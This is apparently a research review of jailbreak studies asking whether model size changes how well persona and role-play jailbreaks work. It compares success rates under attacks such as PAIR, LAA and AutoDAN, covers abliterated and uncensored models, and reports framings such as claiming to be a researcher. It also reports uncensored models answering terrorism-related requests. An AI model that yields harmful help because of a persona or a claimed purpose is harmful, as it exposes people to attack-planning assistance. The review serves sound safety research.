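Even a persona that isn't villainous can affect a jailbreak. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested seven safety-trained models from 2023 and 2024 with open, conscientious, extraverted, agreeable and neurotic personas, based on the Big Five personality traits from psychology. For each of 50 harmful requests, they used three published attack methods (PAIR, LAA and AutoDAN) to prepare jailbreaks against the model without a persona, then reused them unchanged with each persona in the system prompt.

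Without a jailbreak, the models complied with none of the requests, whatever the persona. In 18 of the 21 pairings of model and jailbreak, at least one persona made the jailbreak more successful.

The largest rise was in Llama 2-Chat 7B, where LAA succeeded on 2% of requests without a persona and on 58% with a conscientious one. That persona hardly changed the model's results under the other two attacks. In Llama 3.1 8B, an agreeable persona cut AutoDAN's success rate from 54% to 2%. No trait was consistently safe or dangerous, and Park and colleagues conclude that the effect comes from the combination of persona, model and attack.

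Personas made little difference under LAA for three of the models, Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. Without a persona, 92% to 98% of attacks on them already succeeded, and no persona changed those rates by more than six points. Uncensored models would probably also have success rates too high for a persona to raise much.

Park and colleagues also checked whether the wording of a persona mattered. They had another model write ten paraphrases of each persona and tested them on the 13B Llama 2-Chat under LAA. The five traits kept the same order, with openness having the highest success rate and agreeableness the lowest. But the paraphrases had higher success rates on average than the originals, which reversed the effect of agreeableness. The original wording lowered the success rate from 14% to 6%, while the paraphrases raised it to an average of 18%. A study that uses only one wording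 per persona could therefore get the direction of an effect wrong.

The researchers then trained a simple classifier on the same model's internal activity just before it replied, and the classifier predicted quite accurately whether a jailbreak would succeed. The personas that pushed this activity furthest towards "success" also had the highest success rates. The approach builds on earlier evidence that refusals depend on a single internal pattern, the kind that abliteration cancels. If personas work mainly by weakening that pattern, they should have little left to weaken in an abliterated model. But the finding is only a correlation in one model, and Park and colleagues do not claim that the pattern causes the difference in success rates.

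### Two sizes of Llama 2-Chat

The same study allows one comparison by size because it includes the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2-Chat. Its appendix adds two more lists of harmful requests and 15 everyday roles that users had shared online, such as an English tutor or a data analyst. The table gives the average success rate across the personas or roles, calculated from the individual results, with the lowest and highest rates in brackets.

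| Attack and requests | 7B, no persona | 7B, with personas | 13B, no persona | 13B, with personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, main list | 4% | 2% (0–8%) | 0% | 6% (0–14%) |
| AutoDAN, main list | 16% | 17% (16–18%) | 0% | 5% (0–10%) |
| LAA, main list | 2% | 28% (10–58%) | 14% | 20% (6–38%) |
| LAA, main list, everyday roles | 2% | 52% (10–86%) | 14% | 25% (4–64%) |
| LAA, second list | 0% | 0% (0–0%) | 27% | 26% (7–50%) |
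| LAA, third list | 0% | 0% (0–0%) | 6% | 7% (2–14%) |

On the main list, the personas affected the smaller model far more under LAA. The gap was even wider with the everyday roles, and the 7B model had the higher success rate in 13 of the 15. The role closest to the subject here, a game master who runs a fantasy role-playing game, raised the success rate from 2% to 66% in the 7B model and from 14% to 44% in the 13B model. On their own, these results would be evidence against the claim that larger models are easier to jailbreak through role-play.

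The other rows do not fit that conclusion. Under PAIR and AutoDAN, the 13B model's average rose by five or six points, while the 7B model's hardly changed. With 50 requests, that rise is only about three more successes, so it is weak evidence for the opposite trend. On the second and third lists, the 7B model refused every request under every persona, while the 13B model's rate went up or down depending on the persona. Park and colleagues scored those two lists by searching for refusal phrases. Their own check found that this method wrongly counted about half of the harmless replies as successes, so the 13B figures there may be too high, but the 7B model's zeros are probably correct.

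The 7B and 13B models probably did not face identical prompts either, because the attack methods adapt each prompt to the model they target. Different prompts could therefore explain some of the difference in results between the two sizes. The 13B model is also less than twice the size of the 7B model, a much smaller increase than from 8B to 70B.

The other experiments do not fill this gap. The two toxicity studies of ChatGPT each gave personas to a single model. Liu and colleagues tested one model from each of four developers, and Shen and colleagues compared models with different training. Dolly is the only model in these experiments that never had any refusal training. Testing a larger Dolly with the same prompts would have given better evidence about the claim than all the safety-trained models together.

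## Jailbreak tests on safety-trained models of different sizes

Tests of safety-trained models give mixed results on whether larger models are easier to jailbreak. In the comparison with the widest range of sizes, larger models complied with jailbreaks far less often than smaller ones, but the jailbreak prompts raised the odds of compliance by a similar factor at every size. A survey of about sixty small models found no overall link between size and jailbreak success rate, although some attacks worked better on the larger models in the survey. Training often affects the results more than size does, which matters for uncensored models because their makers have changed that training.

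### Twelve models and the same 400 requests

Pal tested twelve models with 0.5 to 671 billion parameters. Each model received 400 harmful requests, first in plain form and then wrapped in published jailbreak prompts, and a classifier judged the replies. Some of the jailbreak prompts came from the collection of Shen and colleagues, which includes many role-play prompts, while others rely on persuasion or logic. Pal gives no separate figures for role-play.

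| Model | Parameters | Plain | Wrapped | Rise in log-odds | Unclear replies to wrapped requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5B | 11.8% | 70.8% | 2.90 | 31.1% |
| Qwen2.5 | 7B | 8.8% | 51.2% | 2.39 | 12.3% |
| Qwen2.5 | 72B | 1.8% | 12.6% | 2.06 | 1.4% |
| Llama 3.2 | 1B | 16.0% | 65.6% | 2.30 | 24.7% |
| Llama 3.2 | 3B | 10.6% | 53.8% | 2.28 | 17.4% |
| Llama 3.1 | 70B | 3.4% | 17.4% | 1.79 | 2.1% |
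| Gemma 2 | 2B | 16.8% | 65.2% | 2.23 | 21.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 3.8B | 4.8% | 25.4% | 1.91 | 9.2% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 47B | 6.0% | 41.0% | 2.39 | 5.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671B | 1.8% | 12.0% | 2.01 | 0.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Not public | 2.0% | 13.4% | 2.03 | 1.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Not public | 1.8% | 9.4% | 1.73 | 0.6% |

In both families that Pal tested at three sizes, the success rate fell steeply as the models got larger, with and without the wrapper. Wrapped requests succeeded 71% of the time on the smallest Qwen2.5 model and 13% of the time on the largest. If "easier to jailbreak" means complying more often, these results contradict the claim that larger models are easier to jailbreak.

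The uplift from the wrappers hardly depends on model size when measured in log-odds. It lies between 1.7 and 2.9 for all twelve models, which means the wrappers multiplied the odds of success by about 6 to 18. The average was 2.33 for the six smaller models and 2.00 for the six larger ones. The uplift looks much larger for the small models in percentage points, at 59 points for the smallest Qwen2.5 model and 11 for the largest.

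Pal treats even that small gap as weak evidence, because the plain success rates of most large models were only 2% to 3%, and at rates that low, small classifier errors distort log-odds. If the classifier caught 90% of harmful replies and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless ones, the corrected averages would be 2.59 and 2.56. These error rates are assumed, because Pal did not measure the real ones on this set of replies.

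A constant factor like this probably doesn't apply to uncensored models, since Shen and colleagues found that jailbreak prompts barely changed the odds for Dolly, the model they tested that had no refusal training.

### How much of the fall comes from size

The classifier was least accurate on the models with the highest success rates. Pal had a person recheck a tenth of the replies and measured the person's agreement with the classifier on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Agreement was 0.91 for the 72B Qwen2.5 model and 0.71 for the 0.5B one. Nearly a third of the smallest model's replies to wrapped requests were neither a clear refusal nor a clear answer, and the classifier counted some of these as successes.

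As a stress test, Pal subtracted every unclear reply from the successes. This left success rates of 39.7%, 38.9% and 11.2% for the three Qwen2.5 models, from smallest to largest, and 40.9%, 36.4% and 15.3% for the three Llama models. The difference between Qwen2.5 0.5B and 7B almost disappeared, but the rates for the models with about 70 billion parameters were still much lower than those for the small models.

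On this strict count, the uplift, measured as the rise in log-odds, is 1.6, 1.9 and 1.9 for the three sizes of Qwen2.5, and 1.3, 1.6 and 1.6 for Llama, so the larger models now have slightly more uplift than the smallest. However, Pal recorded unclear replies only for wrapped requests. The plain rates may still include some, so the strict count probably understates the small models' uplift. Uplift falls slightly with size in the uncorrected figures and rises slightly in the strict ones, which suggests that size has little effect on uplift in these two families.

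Differences in hosting, rather than size, could also explain the drop in success rate. Pal ran the models of up to 7 billion parameters on a single graphics card in 4-bit form, which saves memory by storing each weight less precisely. The larger models ran on hosting services, which use their own settings and may add filters. The remaining drop occurs exactly between these two groups.

Another test in the paper makes it less likely that hosting explains the 72B Qwen model's low success rate. To find out whether a request's apparent location affects the answer, Pal sent wrapped requests through five cities, and for this test also used a hosting service to reach Qwen2.5 7B and Phi-3.5-mini. The average success rate across cities was about 48% for the Qwen model, compared with 51% when it ran locally, and about 30% for Phi, compared with 25%. This is a rough check because the location test used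 only one of the two collections of jailbreaks, but the hosted 7B model's rate was still far above the 72B model's 13%.

Differences in safety training are harder to rule out. The small Llama models are version 3.2, and the large one is version 3.1. Pal also acknowledges that the larger models in the test tend to be newer or better trained to refuse.

Two models don't fit the size trend, in ways that suggest training matters. Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, had less than half the wrapped success rate of the similar-sized Llama 3.2 3B. The gap depends partly on how the judge treats unclear replies, and it shrinks when they no longer count. Phi was also the only local model that always picked the most likely next word instead of sampling at random, which may have affected its score. Mixtral's rate was more than twice that of Llama 3.1 70B. Mixtral uses only about 13 billion of its 47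 billion parameters for each word, so it arguably belongs with smaller models, but it is also the oldest model in the test. Its design alone cannot explain its high rate, since DeepSeek-V3 has a similar design and was among the hardest models to jailbreak.

Jailbreak success also depends on the kind of request. Under wrapped prompts, Qwen2.5 7B complied with 76% of fraud requests but only 25% of those related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A test with a different mix of requests could therefore give a quite different success rate for the same model.

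### A survey of small models

*Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) covers far more models over a narrower range of sizes. The revised version tests 59 models, from 135 million to about 5 billion parameters, and adds a 12B and a 14B model for comparison. It uses 70 questions and 12 methods, one of which is asking the question without a jailbreak. The first version tested 63 models against eight methods.

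Size barely predicted how easy these safety-trained models were to jailbreak. The rank correlation between a model's size and the average success rate of attacks on it was +0.11, well within what chance would produce. Two automated attacks, AutoDAN and SimpleAdaptive, did work better on larger models, with correlations of 0.44 and 0.50 that remained significant after correcting for the number of tests.

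For plain questions, compliance correlated more strongly with the amount of training text than with model size. Models trained on more text complied less often, with a correlation of −0.49. This advantage disappeared under more sophisticated attacks, where the correlation was +0.15 for SimpleAdaptive and +0.14 for Crescendo, which works over several turns of conversation. Models trained on more text are often newer and have more careful safety training, so the text itself may not be the cause.

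The results for human-written jailbreaks are the most relevant to role-play, because users shared these prompts online, as they did some of Pal's. Wang and colleagues tried five of them on each question and averaged the results. The table compares a smaller and a larger model from each of seven families, with the rise in log-odds calculated from the published rates. A negative number means the jailbreaks worked less well than asking the question directly.

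| Family | Sizes | Plain question | Human-written jailbreaks | Rise in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M, 1B | 13%, 23% | 5%, 41% | −1.01, 0.87 |
| SmolLM | 135M, 1.7B | 49%, 71% | 41%, 72% | −0.32, 0.01 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1B, 3B | 21%, 27% | 7%, 17% | −1.23, −0.60 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5B, 3B | 13%, 14% | 15%, 31% | 0.17, 1.00 |
| H2O-Danube3 | 500M, 4B | 63%, 49% | 36%, 35% | −1.09, −0.56 |
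| Qwen3 | 0.6B, 14B | 36%, 20% | 17%, 21% | −0.97, 0.07 |
| StableLM 2 | 1.6B, 12B | 76%, 19% | 59%, 53% | −0.77, 1.60 |

The larger model has the higher uplift in all seven families and in most other families in the study, though not in Qwen2. With 70 questions, many of the individual differences could be noise, but their consistency across families is unlikely to be due to chance.

Jailbreaks made most of the smallest models less likely to comply. Wang and colleagues suggest that these models cannot follow a long, complicated prompt. To check this, they had another model rate how relevant the replies were to the question. The families that resisted complex attacks best gave the least relevant replies. A small model may therefore look safe under a role-play prompt because it failed to understand the request.

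For StableLM 2, whether the larger model appears safer depends on the type of prompt. The 12B model refused plain questions far more reliably than the 1.6B model, which made it look about four times as safe. But the two were nearly level when tested with human-written jailbreaks, and AutoDAN succeeded more often against the 12B model (86%) than the 1.6B model (66%).

### The same models, opposite results

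Pal tested several of the same models as Wang and colleagues and got very different results. For Llama 3.2 1B, the wrappers in Pal's test raised the log-odds of success by 2.30, while the human-written jailbreaks in Wang and colleagues' test lowered them by 1.23. Pal also found higher success rates for the 1B model than for the 3B model, both with and without a jailbreak, while Wang and colleagues found the reverse.

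Unclear replies explain only part of the gap. Even after Pal's subtraction, wrapped requests succeeded on the 1B model 41% of the time, compared with 7% in the survey. The judges may explain more of it. Wang and colleagues used the HarmBench judge, which Eiras and colleagues found can miss successes written as stories, so it may have undercounted if many jailbroken replies took that form. The two studies also used different questions and different sets of jailbreaks.

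The disagreement limits what we can conclude from either study about models below about 3 billion parameters, but the studies conflict less on larger models. StableLM 2 12B and Qwen3 14B are large enough to follow a jailbreak prompt, and Pal's results suggest that the uplift stays roughly constant from there to 70 billion parameters. People choosing between an 8B and a 70B uncensored model are mostly choosing within that range, so the problems of a 135M model have little bearing on their choice.

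In the survey, the smaller Dolly 3B answered 76% of the plain questions but only 40% of those in human-written jailbreaks, a fall of about 1.6 in log-odds. The answer rate of the 6.9B Dolly barely changed in the test by Shen and colleagues. The two studies used different questions and judges, so the comparison is loose, but it fits the idea that the smaller model has more trouble following jailbreak prompts.

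In the first version of the survey, Wang and colleagues tested Dolly models of 3, 6 and 7 billion parameters. They name Dolly as one of several families in which larger models complied more often, by up to 20%, with plain questions and with jailbreaks written in ordinary language, but they give no separate figure for Dolly in the discussion. This result probably comes closest, among these tests, to supporting the claim for models that rarely refuse. However, the successful replies were very repetitive, so a higher success rate may not mean much more usable harmful text.

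Jailbreak success rates can vary more among models of the same size than between models of different sizes. The survey includes seven chat versions of TinyLlama, all with 1.1 billion parameters, and their average success rates range from 26% to 59%. Two versions of MiniCPM 2B differ only in that one was also trained on preferences between answers. That training raised the average from 42% to 61%, even though developers often use it to make models safer.

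### Role-play prompts in two pairs of models

*Evaluating Roleplay Jailbreak Vulnerability and Defense in Open-Source LLMs* tested role-play directly. Gurung, Ghimire and colleagues, who are master's students at Aalborg University, wrote three role-play versions of each of 520 harmful requests, which gave 1,560 prompts. Their report is not peer-reviewed, but it avoids one of Pal's problems because they ran every model in 4-bit form with the same settings.

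| Model | Plain | Role-play | Rise in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 25.6% | 28.7% | 0.16 |
| Llama 2 13B | 3.8% | 4.1% | 0.08 |
| Falcon 7B | 36.5% | 86.9% | 2.45 |
| Falcon 11B | 81.2% | 90.9% | 0.84 |
| Mistral 7B | 71.2% | 81.8% | 0.60 |
| Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | 22.8% | 23.1% | 0.02 |

The larger Llama 2 model complied much less often than the smaller one, with or without role-play, while the larger Falcon model complied more often than the smaller one. Gurung and colleagues conclude that safety training matters more than size. Meta trained Llama 2 extensively to refuse, whereas the developers of Falcon and Mistral expected users to add their own safeguards.

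The uplift was smaller in the larger model of both pairs, but the averages for Llama 2 combine prompts with very different effects. A role-play prompt built around an expert giving a demonstration cut the 7B model's rate from 25.6% to 8.5%, while one built around a story raised it from 25.6% to 40.0%. The story prompt raised the 13B model's rate from 3.8% to 7.5%. Its effect was much larger in the 7B model in percentage points (14, against fewer than 4 in the 13B model) but nearly the same in log-odds (0.66 and 0.72). This matches Pal's finding that the uplift from jailbreaks varies little with size.

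The Falcon result is the project's closest test of models with few refusals, but role-play raised both models to about 90%, too close to the maximum to show a difference between them. The judge, Llama Guard 3, was also least reliable on Falcon 7B, where its agreement with human labels was only 0.49. The students checked only 50 replies per model, so the size of Falcon 7B's increase is quite uncertain.

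Llama 2 7B's compliance rate on plain requests also looks oddly high. Gurung and colleagues report that the model complied with a quarter of them, while Park and colleagues found that Llama 2-Chat 7B complied with none of theirs. The two projects used different requests and judges, but such a large gap suggests that something in Gurung and colleagues' setup weakened the model's refusals. The comparison between the two sizes of Llama 2 depends on this rate, so it may be unreliable too.

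### The claim that larger models are more vulnerable

The most direct published claim that larger models are easier to jailbreak is in *Model Vulnerability Findings*, a web page by Failure First, a research project that also offers commercial services. It reports jailbreak rates of 59% to 74% for five models with at least 70 billion parameters, 10% to 39% for twelve models with 7 to 13 billion, and about 10% for 34 models with fewer than 7 billion.

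These figures conflict with the other tests for both large and small models. Pal's jailbreaks succeeded only 17% of the time on Llama 3.1 70B and 13% on Qwen2.5 72B. The rates for small models are even harder to reconcile. Jailbreaks succeeded 25% to 71% of the time on Pal's six smallest models, and the models that Wang and colleagues surveyed averaged between 20% and 68% across all methods. A rate of 10% for 34 small models suggests unusually difficult prompts, a strict judge, or many models that could not follow the prompts.

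Failure First does not name the models on the page or say which families they come from. Five large models could easily come from one or two developers with weak safety training, in which case the figures would mostly reflect those developers' choices. The page's hypothesis is that larger models are better at following complex instructions. The survey of small models makes some effect of competence plausible, but the published figures cannot separate that effect from the effect of model family.

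The three size groups also add up to only 51 models, although the page says the project evaluated 190. It doesn't explain how the project chose the 51 or whether they all received the same prompts, and it warns against generalising the rates beyond the project's test conditions. On its own, the page is therefore weak evidence that size makes a model more vulnerable.

### Why pooled and within-family comparisons disagree

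Researchers can measure how ease of jailbreaking varies with model size across models from many developers (a pooled comparison) or among models from one developer (a within-family comparison). The two comparisons can produce opposite results even when every measurement is perfect.

Suppose a careful developer releases a 1B and an 8B model, and jailbreaks succeed on them 30% and 20% of the time. A careless developer releases an 8B and a 70B model with rates of 80% and 70%. Within each family, the rate is 10 points lower for the larger model. But when the two families are pooled, the average rate rises from 30% at 1B to 50% at 8B and 70% at 70B, because the careless developer makes the largest model. Failure First's figures could have arisen this way, but the page doesn't give enough detail to tell.

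A pooled correlation can also be near zero because opposite trends in different model families cancel out. Averaged over all of Wang and colleagues' methods, the success rate in the SmolLM family rose from 35% at 135 million parameters to 59% at 1.7 billion. In Qwen3 it fell from 45% at 0.6 billion to 41% at 4 billion. Jain and colleagues found a similar mismatch between pooled and within-family results for toxicity in base models.

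Comparing models within a family gives better evidence about the effect of size, but those models can still differ in other ways. Developers often train the smaller models partly on a larger model's output, as Meta did for Llama 3.2 and Google for Gemma 3. They may also put more work into the safety of their largest models, since more people use them. In that case the larger model would be safer because of the extra work rather than its size, and uncensoring it would remove much of that advantage.

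Other within-family results are just as mixed. The HarmBench benchmark (Mazeika et al., 2024) tested 33 models against 18 attacks. According to Pal, it found no link between size and robustness within families from 7 to 70 billion parameters. Pal suggests that the newer test may show a steeper trend partly because it includes much smaller models. That cannot be the whole reason, because the drop in Qwen2.5 that survives the stress test occurs between 7 and 72 billion parameters, the range HarmBench covered. The type of attack is a more likely explanation. Pal used fixed, published prompts, which developers can train newer models to recognise, while many of the HarmBench attacks adapt to the model they target.

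Pal also cites two studies that found opposite trends. Yi and colleagues (2025) found that most small models resisted harmful requests less well than large ones, and that size mattered more under jailbreaks than for plain requests. Wu and colleagues (2026) found that larger models were easier to jailbreak among those DeepSeek made by training existing models on the output of its reasoning model R1. One automated attack succeeded on about 33% of attempts at 1.5 billion parameters and 55% at 32 billion.

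The first version of the survey by Wang and colleagues found a similar rise with size in these DeepSeek models without any jailbreak. The 1.5B model complied with 27% of plain questions and the 7B model with 51%. The Qwen2.5 models they were trained from complied with 9% and 26%, so the extra training unintentionally weakened refusals at both sizes and left the DeepSeek models partly uncensored. Since the larger Qwen2.5 model already complied more before this training, the loss of refusals probably doesn't fully explain the rise with size.

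An older paper, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli et al., Anthropic, 2022), varied size and safety training separately. People tried to get harmful replies from models with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters. Among models trained with human feedback to be helpful and harmless, the larger ones were harder to attack, but plain language models showed no trend with size. If that still holds, a 70B model with its refusals removed would lose the advantage that large models had in Pal's test and be about as easy to attack as a small one.

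## Tests of uncensored models

No published study seems to have tested the claim directly by giving uncensored models of several sizes the same role-play prompts. The closest study compared twenty uncensored models without personas and found no relationship between size and compliance. Other tests show that uncensoring can drastically change a single model and that uncensored models of the same size can differ in toxicity.

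### Twenty uncensored models

Anthropic's 2022 tests suggested that larger models are harder to attack only because of their safety training. If so, uncensored models of different sizes should comply about equally often. The best data on this come from *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025), which studied modified models on the public repository Hugging Face. It tested 20 of them and 5 unmodified models on requests for things like election disinformation, criminal instructions and harassment. Another language model graded the replies. Both vague and detailed answers counted as compliance, while nonsense and error messages counted as refusals.

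On average, the uncensored models complied with 74.1% of the requests and the unmodified ones with 18.8%. The peer-reviewed version of *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, published a month later, gives an average of 80.0% for the uncensored models. Both versions conclude that uncensoring worked equally well at every model size, and that some 14B models complied at least as often as 70B ones. One model with about 14B parameters ranked fourth, ahead of many larger ones.

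This is evidence against the claim if "easier to jailbreak" means complying more often, but the test could easily have missed an effect of size. Nearly all the uncensored models had between 14 and 51 billion parameters, because the selection favoured the largest recent model in each family. This left out 8B models, the most common size in the repository data. The study also supports its conclusion with examples from the ranking rather than a correlation. With twenty models, even a moderate correlation between size and compliance could go undetected, since it would have to reach about 0.44 to be distinguishable from chance.

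The twenty models also came from different families, and their makers had uncensored them in different ways. The most compliant model was a merge that included another model on the list, a 24B model that refused more often. Models that combined abliteration with further fine-tuning also ranked near the top for compliance, while those built on Llama were among the least compliant. Sokhansanj concludes that technique and training data matter more than size. The ranking fits that conclusion, but these other differences could still be hiding an effect of size.

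The same data allow a fairer comparison between 14B and 32B versions of Qwen2.5 that the same maker abliterated, presumably by the same method. The study ranks all the models together and does not discuss this pair, but its results are public. Comparing the two would hold the model family and the maker constant, though one pair would not establish a trend, and the study gave neither model a persona.

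Nonsense was also counted as refusal, which makes damaged models look more cautious than they are. The uncensored models produced more errors than the unmodified ones, probably because the modification had made them unstable. If uncensoring damages small models more than large ones, or the reverse, it will distort the comparison between sizes.

### The same model before and after

Testing one model before and after uncensoring avoids comparing models from different families, but it doesn't measure the effect of size. In October 2026 Tech Against Terrorism, a British nonprofit, released the second edition of a benchmark made up of 627 requests that someone planning a terrorist attack might make. Each model gets a score out of 100 for how consistently it refuses, with more weight on the more dangerous subjects. According to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*,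 Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored 97, and an abliterated version of it scored about 3.

The National's *Test shows AI models likely to give advice for terrorist attacks* (2026) reports that all 13 abliterated models in the test failed. A model fails if it gives one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject or scores below 90, and about three in five of the 134 ranked models failed. If abliterated models failed at that rate, the chance of all 13 failing would be about one in 700, so abliteration clearly made a difference. But the 13 failures cannot show whether the larger abliterated models complied more often than the smaller ones, because a model that fully answered one such request and a model that answered all 627 would both fail.

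CBS News gives only one score for an abliterated model, and it is so close to zero that a larger model could hardly do worse. The full scores for these models, sorted by size, would be much more useful. Small size does not seem to make such models refuse again. LBC's *'Nazi coach on call'* describes a copy of an open-weight model, small enough to run on a phone, that answered a request about training a child to become a terrorist.

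Tech Against Terrorism also included two uncensored models in a pilot earlier in 2026. *Guardrails Under Test*, its article about the pilot, reports that the two models complied with 89% and 100% of requests. The pilot graded nearly 2,500 replies from 27 models, or about ninety per model, so the two differed by roughly ten replies. Their near-total compliance is more striking because the requests contained no jailbreaks or follow-up questions.

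The same article cites an earlier experiment that cut the refusal rate of a 70B open-weight model to roughly 1%. Together with the result for the abliterated Llama 3.1 8B, this suggests that uncensoring can remove nearly all refusals at both 8B and 70B, the sizes people most often compare, although the two tests used different requests and measures.

Uncensoring can also make models answer far more legitimate requests. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026) used questions written by US Army and special forces veterans, and some models flatly refused up to 98.2% of them. Abliterating a 20B model already adapted for military use raised its answer rate by 66.5 percentage points, so the original must have answered at most about a third of the questions. The experiment covered only one model size, but it shows why a high answer rate alone is weak evidence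 that a model is dangerous. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face made a similar objection to Tech Against Terrorism's report, telling CBS News that "abliterated" should not be equated with "harmful".

### Whether larger models are harder to uncensor

Uncensoring may work less well on larger models. *Guardrails Under Test* states that abliteration gets harder as models get larger, and that for the largest models the outcome is uncertain and the process often reduces performance. However, the article also cites a successful removal of refusals from Kimi K2, a Chinese model with about a trillion parameters.

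If larger models do keep more of their refusals, the same two models could rank in opposite order under the two meanings of "easier to jailbreak". Suppose an uncensored 8B model complies with 98% of harmful requests and an uncensored 70B model with 80%, and a persona triples the odds of compliance in both. Compliance rises to 99.3% in the small model and 92.3% in the large one. A tester who measures the rise would call the large model easier to jailbreak, because its rate rose by about 12 percentage points and the small model's by only about one. But the large model complies less often with or without the persona, and the persona raises the log-odds of compliance equally in both.

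Users who switch from a thoroughly uncensored 8B model to a partly uncensored 70B one may also find that the larger model refuses plain requests but complies when asked to play a character. Role-play would then seem to work especially well on large models, although the cause would be that the incomplete modification left some refusals in place.

Loss of performance could have the opposite effect. If a large model becomes less coherent after abliteration, it may give worse answers and lose track of a character, and a judge may count some of its replies as failures. A comparison by size would therefore need to test the models' general ability before and after uncensoring, to see whether both sizes lost about the same amount.

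### The effect of the user's stated purpose

Tech Against Terrorism repeated the same requests but varied what the user claimed to be, changing the stated purpose from causing harm to doing research. This is the closest these tests came to role-play, although the models themselves were not given personas.

| | Pilot | Second edition |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 27 | 134 |
| Replies that helped a user who stated a harmful purpose | 17% | Just under 2% |
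| Replies that helped a user who claimed to be a researcher | 42% | 16.9% |
| Rise in log-odds | 1.3 | 2.4 |

The figures for the second edition come from The National, which describes the purported researcher in that test as a safety researcher. The rise in log-odds in that test is close to the average of 2.0 to 2.3 that Pal found for jailbreak prompts. Most of the models in both editions were safety-trained, so this shows again that changing the framing can strongly affect a model that would otherwise refuse.

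The user's stated purpose should have much less effect on an abliterated model. In examples from CBS News, abliterated versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Falcon3-7B gave long lists of suggestions to users who had just said they were terrorists, so a more innocent story could hardly have made the replies more compliant.

The overall averages do not show this and can hide it. The figure of just under 2% probably leaves out the abliterated models, because 13 models that answered nearly everything would alone raise the average of 134 models to almost 10%. The pilot's averages may include its two uncensored models. If they do, and if those two complied with about 95% of requests whatever the user claimed, average compliance among the other 25 models rose from about 11% to 38%. That is a rise of 1.6 in log-odds, compared with 1.3 for all 27. Including uncensored models in an average makes the effect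 of framing look weaker than it is in the other models.

Nobody has reported how stating a purpose changes the results for each uncensored model separately, sorted by size. Tech Against Terrorism could calculate this without a new experiment if it already tested its abliterated models with all the stated purposes. The result would be the closest available estimate of how framing affects large and small uncensored models, though a claim about the user may not affect a model in the same way as asking it to play a character.

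### Toxicity among models of the same size

The studies described so far measured whether models help with harmful requests, not how toxic their language is. *Unmasking the Imposters* (Tuck and Verma, 2024) compared the toxicity of five uncensored models with that of the safety-trained versions of Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2 7B. It also included OpenAI's closed model GPT-4o. Tuck and Verma first trained the open models further on about 91,000 real tweets, some of them from collections of hate speech and offensive language. Each model then paraphrased human tweets while keeping the same emotion, and a Detoxify classifier scored the results.

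Many of the uncensored models wrote more toxic tweets than the safety-trained ones. Some came close to the human tweets, which were more toxic than those of most models. But the uncensored version of Qwen2 and both uncensored versions of Llama 3 were comparatively mild, which leaves the two built on Mistral as the more toxic ones. The safety-trained Llama 3 wrote more toxic tweets than most other safety-trained models.

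Size cannot explain these differences, since all the open models had 7 or 8 billion parameters. The original model seems to affect toxicity even after similar uncensoring. Three of the five uncensored models belong to the Dolphin series, with one version for each of the three original models. The mild Qwen2 model and one of the more toxic Mistral models are both Dolphins, although the three Dolphin versions were not trained identically.

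Two features of the experiment make it hard to isolate the effect of uncensoring. First, training on offensive tweets may have weakened the original models' safety training, making them more like the uncensored ones. Second, Tuck and Verma discarded replies containing typical chatbot phrases, including refusals, along with tweets that were too short or garbled. This removed 12.3% of the tweets from the safety-trained Qwen2 but only 2.0% from its uncensored version. If Qwen2 mostly refused to rewrite the nastiest tweets, its remaining tweets would look milder than if it had rewritten them all.

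In the 2024 study of community models, an uncensored Llama-2-7B was far more toxic than an abliterated Gemma-2-2B. This gap may not be due to size, since Tuck and Verma found clear differences between model families even when the models were nearly the same size. They leave larger and smaller models to future work.

Uncensoring also seems to affect some kinds of harmful output much more than others. In Sokhansanj's results, compliance with requests for harmful instructions, such as phishing scripts, rose from almost zero in the unmodified models to over 75% in the uncensored ones. Compliance with requests for biased content rose the least. The unmodified models already complied with those requests fairly often, and the uncensored models were much less likely to comply with them than with other requests. Sokhansanj suggests that people who uncensor models do not prioritize bias when choosing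 training examples.

Contempt for a group is a large part of what readers find toxic, and a model can become far more likely to explain a crime without becoming much more likely to disparage anyone. Its tone can also stay pleasant. CBS News reports that the abliterated Llama 3.1 8B called one request for help with terrorism "a clever and concerning plan!" Removing refusals leaves much of a chatbot's friendly manner in place, so an abliterated model may need a persona or further training before it writes cruelly.

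### Models fine-tuned for role-play

Fine-tuning a model for role-play could change its toxicity more directly than abliteration does, because it teaches the model how characters talk. It could also weaken refusals as a side effect, which happened with the extra training of the DeepSeek models. But no published study seems to compare the safety of role-play models across several sizes. Sokhansanj used "roleplay" as one of the search terms for finding modified models, but reports no separate results for role-play models.

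Tuck and Verma also trained models to imitate a particular kind of writing, and their results varied with the original model even though all the models were trained on the same tweets. A developer who trains an 8B and a 70B model on the same stories might likewise get two models that differ in toxicity for reasons other than size, particularly if the original models come from different families. If the stories also differ, comparing the two finished models would show almost nothing about the effect of size.

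Tech Against Terrorism found one uncensored model with an extremist persona. LBC reports that a self-described National Socialist gave the persona to a model without guardrails and sold access for $14.88, a price that refers to neo-Nazi number codes. The chatbot answered questions about explosives and biological toxins and wrote a tribute to a named terrorist.

The case shows that people give uncensored models personas for harmful purposes, but it doesn't show that the persona made this model more compliant. The 13 abliterated models failed the same benchmark, and no result is available for this chatbot's underlying model without the persona. The persona may have done more to set the tone of the answers, or to attract customers, than to make the model answer.

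### What near-total compliance would mean

If better tests found that uncensored models of every size comply with at least 97% of harmful requests, the claim would be wrong about compliance rates, at least for practical purposes. The 8B model would almost always give the user an answer, so the 70B model could comply only slightly more often.

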